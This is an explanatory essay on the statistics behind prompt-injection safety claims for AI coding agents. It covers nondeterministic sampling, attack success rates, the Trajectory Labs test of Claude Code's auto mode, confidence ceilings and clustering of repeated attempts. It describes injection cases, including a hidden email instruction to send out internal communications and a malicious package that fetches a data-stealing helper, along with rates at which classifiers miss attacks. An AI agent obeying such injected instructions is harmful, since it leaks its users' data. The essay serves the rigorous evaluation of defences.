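# How Many Tests Support a Claim About a Language Model's Safety

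## What a safety claim says and what counts as one test

A large language model is a program that continues text, producing a reply to a prompt one small piece at a time. Companies now build these models into agents, which read web pages and files, run commands and send messages on a user's behalf. Developers and outside firms they hire test whether an attacker can make such an agent act against its user, and they publish the result as a sentence with a number in it. In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported, for example, that none of 720 attack attempts had succeeded against three of its models in Claude Code, its tool for programmers.

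A language model can give different outputs for the same input, and this causes almost every difficulty in reading a safety claim. Someone who knows ordinary software might read the result above as a pass, because a conventional program usually gives the same output for the same input, so one test per input is enough.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

Models work in tokens, units of text that average about 3.5 English characters for Claude, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and then draws one token at random in accordance with them (this is *sampling*). The drawn token joins the text, and the next step begins. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the favourite. If token *i* has score z_i and the temperature is T, then

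p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose that at some point in a reply only two tokens matter, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful command. The refusal token scores 5 points higher. At a temperature of 1, the harmful token comes up about once in 149 draws. At 0.5, it comes up about once in 22,000. At zero, the software always picks the token with the top score, so the harmful token should never appear.

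Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical replies. Anthropic warns its customers of this, and OpenAI gives a similar warning, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes. Replies can vary because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A busy server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Other users' requests can therefore change the last digits of a token's score. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a change that small is enough to swap their ranking, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026).

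For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), Horace He sent the open model Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". That difference is harmless, but if the rarer version had contained a leaked password, a tester who ran the prompt ten times would have had about a 92% chance of never seeing it.

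He also showed that the variation disappears when the arithmetic is rewritten so that batch size doesn't affect it. All 1,000 replies then matched. The fix slows the model (42 seconds against 26 in a trial on a smaller model) and requires control of the server, which outside testers of a commercial model don't have. Some models don't let users set the temperature either, including Claude Opus 5, according to *Day 0 Support*, a guide from LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to models.

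Small differences in a model's output can grow when it runs as an agent. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes an agent as a loop in which the model's text becomes an action, the action returns an observation, and the observation enters the text the model reads next. One different token can change a search query, which returns a different page and leads to a different command. Web pages also change, databases update and connections time out, so runs can differ even when the model's random sampling is fixed. Evaluators still often treat models as deterministic, which *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* repeatedly criticizes. A single run of an agent is better understood as one sample from a range of possible runs, and a tester can hope to estimate the rate at which a behavior occurs across them.

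### Prompt injection, scenarios, attempts and graders

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in content a model reads (a web page, email or file) and meant to make the model act against its user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released with the model, gives the example of an agent asked to summarise an email that contains hidden text telling it to send out all recent internal communications. The attack succeeds if the agent obeys as though its user had asked. One planted page can reach every agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't need to know who the victim is. The danger is greatest where an agent can both see private data and act on the user's behalf.

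Randomness can change the result of a test. In *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, a post for the security firm NCC Group, Jose Selvi (2024) tried an injection meant to make an application always answer "Secure". The application answered "Insecure", so the attack appeared to have failed. Selvi then sent the same text several more times, and it worked. A tester who stopped after the first try would have reported that the application was resistant.

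For this reason testers separate the situation from the run. A *scenario* is a test situation with a task, a place for the attack and a harmful goal. An *attempt* is one run of one attack against one *configuration*, and it counts as a success or a failure for the attacker. A configuration is the model together with its settings, system prompt, tools, surrounding software and safeguards. The system prompt contains the product maker's standing instructions, which come before the user's. In *CodeIPI*, the UK AI Security Institute's test for coding agents, the agent works in a sealed container with Python and ordinary programming tools. The testers have planted decoy secrets in a file and in the system's settings, and some of the material contains an injection. The April 2026 version has 35 samples with an injection and 10 harmless ones, which show whether an agent also raises false alarms.

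A *grader*, which can be a program, another model or a person, then decides whether the attack succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, an agent under attack might say that it ignored a suspicious instruction after it has already sent the file. A grader can also mistake a failed attack for a successful one. Selvi warns that a model may respond to an injection with an invented list of its secret instructions.

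The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that succeed. Developers also report how many scenarios the attacker broke at least once, which can give a very different impression of the same runs. In one coding test in the Opus 5 system card, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded (about 45 of 8,000), but these successes were spread over 13 of the 40 scenarios.

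In the same table, against Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, the attacker broke 8 scenarios with no added safeguards and 11 with a safeguard switched on. A filter that looks for injections is unlikely to help the attacker, so the difference is probably due to chance.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

The 720 attempts come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026). Claude Code ordinarily asks the user to approve commands one by one. In auto mode, a program called a classifier checks them instead and blocks those it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Detectors that Anthropic calls probes also scan the agent's tool results for signs of injected instructions.

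Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack this arrangement. The testers used 72 prompt injection scenarios that they kept from Anthropic, and ran each one 10 times. No attempt succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The claim needs to state every condition in the table below, because changing any of them could change the result.

| Field | What Anthropic reported | Why it matters |
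|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 | Another model may fail where these held |
| Product version | Claude Code v2.1.205 | Updates alter prompts, tools and checks |
| Date | Latest public software as of July 17, 2026 | Services change behind a stable name |
| Reasoning effort | High | More or less reasoning can change behaviour |
| Safeguards | Auto mode on | The same models without it are a different configuration |
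| Browser tools | Trajectory Labs' own connection to Chrome | The companies' own browser extensions, and the safeguards in them, played no part |
| Origin of the attacks | Optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model | Nobody tuned them to the three models under test |
| Definition of success | An action that would, outside a test, do irreversible harm, such as data theft, fraud or credential phishing | A lesser lapse may count as a failure for the attacker |
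| Number of tests | 72 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Determines how low a rate the test can detect |
| Tester and sponsor | Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic | Readers can judge independence |

This is a fuller list than most such claims come with, but it has gaps. Anthropic did not name the grader or specify whether the ten attempts at a scenario reused one attack text or tried ten different ones, which would be rather different tests.

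The date is also ambiguous. July 17 identifies the version of Claude Code, but the system card for Opus 5 is dated July 24. Either Trajectory Labs had early access to the model or it ran the tests later with the July 17 software. If it had early access, readers would need to know which *snapshot* it received. A snapshot is a fixed set of model weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Developers take several snapshots during training and release only the last one to customers.

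A full model ID would show which model a claim covers. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that each ID refers to one unchanging snapshot, but warns that the safety classifiers and sampling software around the model can change and occasionally shift its behaviour. Anthropic also tells Claude Code users that short names, called aliases, move to newer versions over time and that only the full name identifies a fixed version. A claim about "Opus in Claude Code" would therefore refer to different versions in different months, so it should include both the snapshot and the date.

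Trajectory Labs ran the same scenarios against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the coding tool Codex v0.144.5. The success rate was 5.83% of attempts in Auto-review mode, where an automated reviewer checks the agent's actions, and 19.03% in Full Access mode. The Claude models averaged 0.09% with auto mode switched off. The comparison is not quite equal, because GPT-5.6 Sol ran at "max" reasoning effort and the Claude models ran at "high".

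These comparison figures also help readers interpret a zero, which can mean that a model is robust or that the test is broken, perhaps because the injected text never reached the model. The successes against GPT-5.6 Sol show that at least some of the attacks worked and that the grader could recognise a success.

They also show what the 720 refers to. Forty-two successes in 720 attempts make 5.83%, and 137 make 19.03%, so GPT-5.6 Sol evidently faced 720 attempts in each mode. The 0.09% cannot come from 720 attempts, because even one success would be 0.14%. It fits two successes in 2,160 attempts, or 720 for each of three Claude models. If so, two attacks succeeded against the Claude models without auto mode and none succeeded with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The models resisted nearly every attack even without auto mode, so the evaluation is decent evidence of how well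 they resist these attacks but weak evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

Other tests in the same announcement measured auto mode more directly, and they did find failures. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions, and the classifier missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it. In a separate study of plainly dangerous commands, auto mode let through 116 of 1,053, or 11%. These results don't contradict Trajectory Labs' finding that no attack succeeded, because the tests used different attacks and measured different things. Apollo measured the classifier's decisions, whereas Trajectory Labs measured whether an attack on the whole agent ended in harm.

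Anthropic noted in a footnote that a new version of OpenAI's Auto-review had come out the week before and could change the results, so the comparison with Codex was already partly out of date when it appeared. The part of the claim about Claude will also go out of date as Anthropic releases new versions of Claude Code.

Developers have no agreed form for such disclosures. VentureBeat compared what four leading developers had published on prompt injection by June 2026 and found that no two matched. Anthropic had tested four kinds of agent use, and OpenAI had tested one. Google had moved the subject into a separate safety document, and Meta had published no such report for its closed model.

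### Three kinds of claim

People use test results to support three quite different statements, and the wording often slides from one to another.

The claim "this can happen" is the easiest to establish. One success is enough, provided that someone has checked it was real. Selvi's repeated injection established that the application could be manipulated, and the earlier failure did not weaken that finding. A single success doesn't show how often this happens, which might be one run in two or one in a million.

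Counting attempts can support a claim of the form "This happens at most at rate *p* under these conditions." The claim needs a number of tests, a stated level of confidence and the fields in the table. A success does not automatically refute it, since a ceiling of 1% allows for some. For example, if the 720 attempts on each model in the Trajectory Labs result were independent, they would support, with 95% confidence, a ceiling of roughly 0.4% on the success rate of similar attacks against that model.

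"This cannot happen" is a claim about every possible run and every possible attack, so one verified occurrence refutes it. Failed attempts to make it happen cannot prove the claim, however many there are, for two separate reasons.

The first is arithmetic. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no successes in N attempts is (1 − *p*)^N. With 720 attempts and a true rate of 1 in 100, that chance is less than 1 in 1,000, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. The chance rises to about 49% at a true rate of 1 in 1,000 and about 93% at 1 in 10,000, so a model with the rarest of these weaknesses would usually pass the test. More attempts make lower rates detectable, but (1 − *p*)^N is never zero for any *p* below 1, so some small rate is always compatible with a perfect score. Even a small rate matters for a heavily used product, where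 a 1-in-10,000 event may happen every day.

The second reason is that an attacker can think of a scenario outside the 72 tested, and no amount of repeating those 72 would show what happens in it. Within a day of the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described a possible example in a blog post named after it, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A malicious software package could contain instructions for the agent to download some "model files" before running the tests, using a helper program built to steal data. The request looks like a routine programming step. Willison could not see how any version of auto mode would catch it, and wanted more independent confirmation before accepting that Anthropic had solved the problem.

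Anthropic's announcement cautions that auto mode relies on classifiers and "does not eliminate risk". A few weeks earlier, Cat Wu of Anthropic had made a stronger claim at a public event, saying "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", in remarks that Willison quotes. The written caution proved more accurate. Before the end of August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported a working attack on auto mode, as Willison relates in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026).

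A claim that something is impossible needs a different kind of support, an argument from how the system is built. For example, the CodeIPI container has no outbound network connection, so as long as it works as designed, an agent inside it cannot send a stolen secret to a stranger's server, whatever text the model produces. Willison drew a similar lesson from the auto mode announcement and resolved to look for a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Restricting access this way makes a coding agent less useful, since most of its usefulness comes from access to data and tools.

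## How many tests a low failure rate requires

None of the 720 attempts on each Claude model succeeded, which rules out a high success rate but not a low one. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chances of another, arithmetic gives the highest success rate that the results leave possible. Ten attempts at the same scenario are unlikely to be independent, so the upper limit that a real test supports is usually somewhat higher than the calculated one.

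### The ceiling after a clean test

The chance of a clean run of *n* attempts, (1 − *p*)^n, shrinks as the success rate *p* grows. The 95% ceiling is the value of *p* at which it has shrunk to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 720 attempts, this gives an upper bound of 0.415% on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in 720 attempts would be less than 5%.

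Statisticians call this ceiling an upper confidence bound. The 95% means that a tester who always uses this procedure will get a ceiling at or above the true rate in at least 95% of tests, whatever the true rates are. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular model's rate is below 0.415%. That probability depends on which rates seemed plausible before the test.

Taking logarithms of both sides turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is very close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p for small *p*, the ceiling is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. For 720 attempts it gives 0.417%. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6.

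The rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for people who monitor drug safety, and regulators expect companies to apply it when a trial has found no case of a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no cases does not show that a treatment is harmless. It advises researchers who combine medical studies to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

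Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, recommend the exact formula over the shortcut because it works at any confidence level, and they also run it backwards to plan a trial. To show that a rate is below p₀ with a clean result, a tester needs

n ≥ ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p₀)

The cancer drug cisplatin, for example, permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, doctors can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. Seven patients are enough only because 31% is a high rate.

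Thirty attempts without a failure give a ceiling of 9.5%. That number is high because the test was small, but it is easy to mistake for an estimate of how often the model fails. The same problem arises in drug safety, where the rule of three can overstate the frequency of a side effect that nobody saw in the trials.

### Planning a test

The ceiling is inversely proportional to the number of attempts, so a ceiling ten times lower takes ten times as many. Successes raise the requirement further. With one success, the tester needs enough attempts that the probability of seeing one or fewer successes would be 5% if the true rate were at the ceiling. The 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7 with one success and 6.3 with two. The table gives the smallest number of independent attempts that supports each ceiling.

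| Confidence | Successes | Ceiling of 1% | Ceiling of 0.1% | Ceiling of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 95% | 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 47,437 |
| 95% | 2 | 628 | 6,294 | 62,956 |
| 99% | 0 | 459 | 4,603 | 46,050 |
| 99% | 1 | 662 | 6,636 | 66,381 |
| 99% | 2 | 838 | 8,403 | 84,057 |

Going from 95% to 99% confidence requires about 50% more tests, a small increase compared with what a lower ceiling on the failure rate requires. These numbers hold when the tester fixes the number of tests in advance.

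Running more than the minimum of 299 attempts mostly reduces the chance that a good model fails the test through bad luck. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% ceiling, has only a 74% chance of getting through 299 attempts without a success, which the minimum test requires. If the tester instead plans 628 attempts and accepts up to two successes, the same model has a 97% chance of meeting the same ceiling.

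Existing test suites are long enough for the first column of the table but too short for the rest. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight widely used suites. Seven have at least 299 prompts, so a clean result on any of them would support a 1% ceiling. AdvBench, a well-known set of 520 harmful requests, could support a ceiling of 0.57%. None has the 2,995 prompts that a 0.1% ceiling requires. The longest has 2,100, but these are multiple-choice questions about safety, so even a perfect score would be poor evidence of how a model responds to attacks.

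A person deciding whether to release a model may care less about a ceiling than about how far a clean result should change their mind. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two possible rates predict the result. For a clean result, with a rate of *p* set against a rate half as high, the ratio is

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

For 720 clean attempts and rates of 0.5% and 0.25%, Λ is about 0.16, so the odds in favour of the higher rate fall by a factor of about six. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is about 0.70, so someone who began at even odds would lower their probability for the higher rate only from 50% to 41%.

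How small the ratio should be depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and the two rates were equally likely before testing. Kaur shows that release then makes sense only if Λ is 0.01 or less. Deciding between 1% and 0.5% by this standard takes 915 clean tests, and deciding between 0.01% and 0.005% takes 92,097. Each is about three times the number needed for a 95% ceiling, because the standard of proof is higher and a rate of *p*/2 is harder to tell from *p* than zero is.

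Under the same calculation, a test that produces a success can still count in a model's favour. 520 prompts would produce about five successes at a rate of 1%, and between two and three at 0.5%. Exactly one success is about seven times as likely at the lower rate, so it is evidence for that rate over the higher one. A long test with one success may therefore support a developer's case better than a short test with none.

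### Several ceilings for the same result

Statisticians have more than one way to calculate a 95% limit, and the choice changes the number a developer can publish. These are the upper limits for 0 successes in 720 attempts:

| Method | Upper limit | Formula when there are no successes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, one-sided | 0.415% | 1 − 0.05^(1/n) |
| Exact, two-sided (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.511% | 1 − 0.025^(1/n) |
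| Wilson, two-sided | 0.531% | z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior, one-sided | 0.415% | 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)) |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior, one-sided | 0.266% | 95th percentile of a Beta(½, n + ½) distribution |
| Normal approximation | 0% | 0 + 1.96 × 0 |

The two exact limits differ because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of setting the upper limit too low and another 2.5% chance of setting the lower limit too high. After zero successes, the lower limit is zero, which cannot be too high, so the second 2.5% goes unused and the upper limit is effectively a one-sided 97.5% limit. Standard software often returns the two-sided version by default, so researchers should name the method when they publish an upper limit.

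The Wilson interval is based on the normal distribution. It includes every true rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), calculated from *p* rather than the observed rate. With no successes, the highest such *p* is z²/(n + z²), where z = 1.96.

A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. It gives the probability that the rate lies in a given range, which the exact method cannot provide. The uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After a test with no failures, it gives the same ceiling as the exact one-sided method would with one more clean attempt, so the two methods' ceilings for the same test agree to three decimal places.

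The Jeffreys prior gives more weight than the uniform prior to rates near 0% and near 100%. It puts about 4.5% of its probability on rates below 0.5%, compared with 0.5% for the uniform prior, so it produces a lower ceiling after a clean test. However, at some true rates, that ceiling is too low more often than the stated 5% of the time. If the true rate were 0.3%, a model would still complete 720 attempts without a failure about 11% of the time, and the Jeffreys ceiling of 0.266% would then be below the true rate. With the exact method, the ceiling is too low at most 5% of the time, whatever the true rate.

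In *Position*, a paper on error bars for language model tests, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. They consider the exact interval too cautious because it is often wider than necessary. Their advice is reasonable for measuring a model's accuracy, where overestimates and underestimates do similar harm. In a safety claim, understating the risk is usually the worse error, so the exact one-sided bound seems the better default. After a test with no failures, it is not meaningfully higher than the upper bound from a uniform prior.

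A developer can defend using the Jeffreys prior, but should choose it before seeing the results. Switching to it afterwards would lower the published upper bound on the failure rate by more than a third without any additional attempts.

### When the usual error bar has no width

Many published error bars come from the normal approximation, the last row of the table. The central limit theorem implies that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve around the true value. If the observed rate is p̂, the 95% interval is

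p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

With no successes, p̂ and the expression under the square root are both zero. The interval then runs from 0% to 0%, as if the test had left no uncertainty. With one, two or three successes in 720 attempts, the lower end of the interval falls below zero, which is impossible for a rate.

Bowyer and colleagues found such bars in real results, including a test of tool use with 20 questions, and then measured how often the method fails in general. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 tests in all. Because they knew the true rates, they could check how often each kind of interval contained them. At 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and less often on shorter tests. The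 Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated confidence at every length.

The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points comes from a simulation that spread its true rates evenly between 0% and 100%, so few of them were as low as the rates in a safety claim. At a true rate of 0.1%, nearly half of all 720-attempt tests end with no successes, and each of those tests produces a zero-width interval that excludes the true rate. The nominal 95% interval then contains the true rate only about 51% of the time.

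People usually defend the approximation by saying that it works well on large benchmarks. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026) calls it largely accurate for them, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it for benchmarks with thousands of examples. They also argue that the better methods are just as easy to apply and do no worse on large benchmarks, so a tester has little reason to work out whether a benchmark is large enough for the approximation.

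The reply holds for a model that answers 80% of 5,000 questions correctly. It can fail for rare events even when the test is large, because the approximation needs a fair number of both successes and failures. In 10,000 attempts at a true rate of 0.01%, the attacker would get one success on average and none 37% of the time. With no successes, the interval would have zero width, even though the test was far longer than the ones Bowyer and colleagues were worried about.

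Arawjo also complains that when AI companies draw error bars on published charts, they mostly extend them only one standard error on each side. Such a bar covers the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to assume it almost certainly does. The remedy is to roughly double the bar's length, but this doesn't help when a model has no recorded failures, because the calculated standard error is then zero.

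### Comparing two models or two safeguards

Developers often want to claim that a new model is safer than the old one, or that a safeguard works. Supporting such a claim takes many more tests than showing that one model's failure rate is below a given limit. Kaur calculates that distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes about 4,670 tests of each model, whereas 299 tests without a failure are enough to support a claim that one model's rate is below 1%.

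The larger figure gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, while keeping the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The standard formula for the number of attempts per model is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates, so detecting a small difference takes many attempts. For rates of 0.2% and 0.5%, it gives about 6,080 attempts per model.

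With 720 attempts each, those two models would average 1.4 and 3.6 successes. In about 23% of such comparisons, the worse model would have the same number of successes as the better one or fewer. If models' true rates are this low and this close, their ranking on a test of this length therefore depends partly on luck.

*PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how models adapt to a user's state, shows how to report a comparison like this. In one part, the models committed 6 safety failures in 72 cases with a special set of instructions and 1 in 72 without them. Given seven failures in total, chance alone would divide them at least this unevenly about 12% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. The 95% interval for the difference in failure rates ran from 0.6 percentage points lower with the instructions to 15.7 points higher. The paper reported the imbalance as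 a reason for further study and did not claim that the instructions were harmful.

Anthropic's comparison of Claude Code with and without auto mode has even fewer successes. Across the three Claude models, 0 of 2,160 attempts succeeded with auto mode on, and 2 of 2,160 succeeded with it off, judging from the rounded rate of 0.09%.

If auto mode had no effect, each of the two successes would have been equally likely to occur in either group, and both would occur in the unguarded group about one time in four. Fisher's test also counts the equally uneven split in the other direction, which gives a probability of about 50%. Anthropic wrote that it ran the comparison "to illustrate the power of this defense-in-depth approach", but two successes are too few to illustrate that.

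They also don't show that auto mode is useless. The method *PresenceBench* used gives a 95% interval for its effect that runs from a reduction of 0.34 percentage points to an increase of 0.10. That range includes the possibility that auto mode stops every attack the models would otherwise fall for.

Even if auto mode's safeguard blocked every attack, at least six attacks would have to succeed without it for the difference to reach the usual threshold for significance. At the apparent rate of successful attacks on the unguarded models, a tester would need about 8,500 attempts in each mode to have an 80% chance of seeing that many.

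Testing the safeguard with attacks that often get past the model requires fewer attempts. In the same evaluation, for example, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded about 137 times in 720 attempts in Full Access mode and 42 times in 720 in Auto-review mode, a difference of 13.2 points (95% interval roughly 10 to 17). That many attempts were plenty because there were many successes to prevent. If an attack succeeds 20% of the time and a safeguard halves that rate, about 200 attempts in each mode are enough to detect the reduction. The result would apply to the attacks tested, and the safeguard might do better or worse against the rarer ones that get past a stronger model.

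Testing both sides on the same cases can also reduce the number of tests needed. Some cases are harder for everyone, and as Bowyer and colleagues explain, a paired comparison cancels out that shared difficulty. Anthropic had paired data in its study of dangerous commands, where 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among ordinary permission requests and auto mode judged the same commands. Only the 806 cases where the tester and auto mode disagreed can show which is better. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode let through. Chance cannot explain that split, so auto mode clearly caught more of these commands than the testers did.

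## Why repeating the same attack adds less than it seems

The ceiling of about 0.4% is calculated as if the 720 attempts on each Claude model in the Trajectory Labs evaluation were independent. But the ten attempts at each of the 72 scenarios share a task, a hiding place for the injection, a harmful goal, and perhaps the attack text, so a tester may learn little from the tenth attempt that they didn't learn from the first nine.

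### Variation between scenarios and between repeats

Suppose two models each obey 1% of injections overall. The first obeys in 1% of runs in every scenario. The second always obeys in one scenario out of every hundred and never obeys in the rest. A test of 72 scenarios with ten runs each would catch the first model obeying at least once 99.9% of the time, but it would miss the second model's failures nearly half the time. The second model does the same thing every time a scenario is run, so the nine runs after the first add no information about it.

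Real models fall between these extremes, and statisticians use the intra-cluster correlation, *r*, to measure where. A cluster is a group of related tests, here the repeats of one scenario.

r = variance between scenarios / (variance between scenarios + variance between repeats)

The correlation *r* is 0 for the evenly weak model and 1 for the patchy one. If attacks succeed at an overall rate *p*, then after one success in a scenario, another attempt there succeeds with probability *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). For example, if *p* is 0.5% and *r* is 0.3, one success raises the next attempt's chance of success to about 30%.

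Clustering makes a measured rate less precise than the number of attempts suggests. With *m* repeats of each scenario, its variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

effective sample size = total attempts / design effect

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the design effect to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Error bars widen with the square root of the design effect, so a value of 1.5 makes them about 22% wider.

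*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, five from each of four models. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.9, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones.

Repeating a scenario cannot raise its effective sample size above 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between repeats. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives this limit for models that rated the same items ten times each. On one benchmark, the correlation between ratings of an item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.50, no number of ratings would be equivalent to more than two independent ones.

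Repeats add the least information when the temperature is zero and the replies barely change. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, runs each of its 225 short scenes 30 times. Counting all 6,750 runs as independent would have made the standard error about 5.5 times too small, so the benchmark uses a sample size of 225 and uses the repeats only to report how often the runs agree.

Clustering can also make a comparison more precise, as in the paired comparisons described earlier, where several models answer the same prompts. *Who Gets Named* warns against widening the error bars for such a comparison, because they should be narrower.

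### The ceiling for 0 of 720

If the ten repeats of each scenario always agreed, the 720 attempts would provide only as much information as 72. The ceiling would then be 1 − 0.05^(1/72), or about 4.1%, which is about ten times the ceiling for independent attempts. The table gives the ceilings for cases between these two.

| Correlation *r* | Effective sample size | Ceiling from effective sample size | Ceiling from a beta-binomial model |
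|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.42% | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.79% | 0.59% |
| 0.3 | 195 | 1.5% | 0.96% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| 0.9 | 79 | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% | 4.1% |

Kaur advises against the calculation in the third column, although it is the obvious one. The exact formula needs a whole number of independent tests, and an effective sample size is only an approximation. That approximation is based on variance, while the ceiling after a clean test depends on the chance of no successes. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives every scenario its own success rate and calculates that chance directly. It produces the lower ceilings in the last column.

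A clean test doesn't show which row applies. When no attack succeeds, the variance between scenarios and the variance between repeats are both zero, so the formula for *r* becomes zero divided by zero. If the evenly weak model and the patchy model both passed, they would have the same record of ten failed attacks in each of 72 scenarios.

A tester can report the ceilings for both extremes, 0.4% and 4.1%, or use the correlation from a similar test that had successes. For example, attacks in the same 72 scenarios succeeded about 137 times against GPT-5.6 Sol in Full Access mode. The number of successes in each scenario would give a correlation for that model, though the correlation might differ for the Claude models.

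The right ceiling also depends on which scenarios the claim covers. If the claim is only about the average success rate over those same 72 scenarios, each scenario has a fixed rate, and every repeat is an independent draw at that rate. For any given average, a clean test is most likely when all the scenarios have the same rate, so 0.4% remains a valid ceiling however much their rates differ. The penalty for clustering applies when the claim extends to similar scenarios that nobody ran, which is probably how most readers understand a safety claim.

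### Clustering in the Claude Opus 5 results

In the coding test from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the 0.56% of attempts that succeeded with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards broke 13 of the 40 scenarios. If the 200 attempts at each scenario had been independent, about 27 scenarios would have broken:

40 × [1 − (1 − 0.0056)^200] ≈ 27

The older Claude Opus 4.8 shows the same pattern more clearly. Under the same conditions, 7.03% of attempts succeeded. If those successes had been spread at random, they would almost certainly have broken all 40 scenarios, but 17 scenarios each withstood all 200 attempts.

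A small correlation between attempts in the same scenario is enough to explain the Opus 5 figures. A beta-binomial model that reproduces both the 0.56% and the 13 broken scenarios has a correlation *r* of about 0.026. After one success in a scenario, another attempt there would succeed only about 3% of the time. But with 200 attempts per scenario, even this correlation gives a design effect of about 6, so the 8,000 attempts are equivalent to roughly 1,300 independent ones.

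The computer-use test, in which the model operates a graphical interface, had 14 scenarios with 200 attempts at each. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All 15 were in the same scenario, where the attacker succeeded 7.5% of the time. If every attempt had independently had the same chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded in about nine scenarios.

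The average of 0.54% does not describe any of the 14 scenarios, and it is little help in estimating how common weak scenarios are. One of the 14 was broken, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of similar scenarios that 200 attempts would break is about 30%.

In each of the four computer-use configurations that Anthropic tested, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in exactly one scenario. Without extended reasoning, the attack success rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when Anthropic turned on its injection probes. Anthropic attributes this increase, which amounts to one extra success, to noise. With extended reasoning, the probes cut the successes from 15 to 7. If the same scenario was involved each time, that comparison shows only how the probes performed in that scenario, and the other 2,600 attempts add nothing to it.

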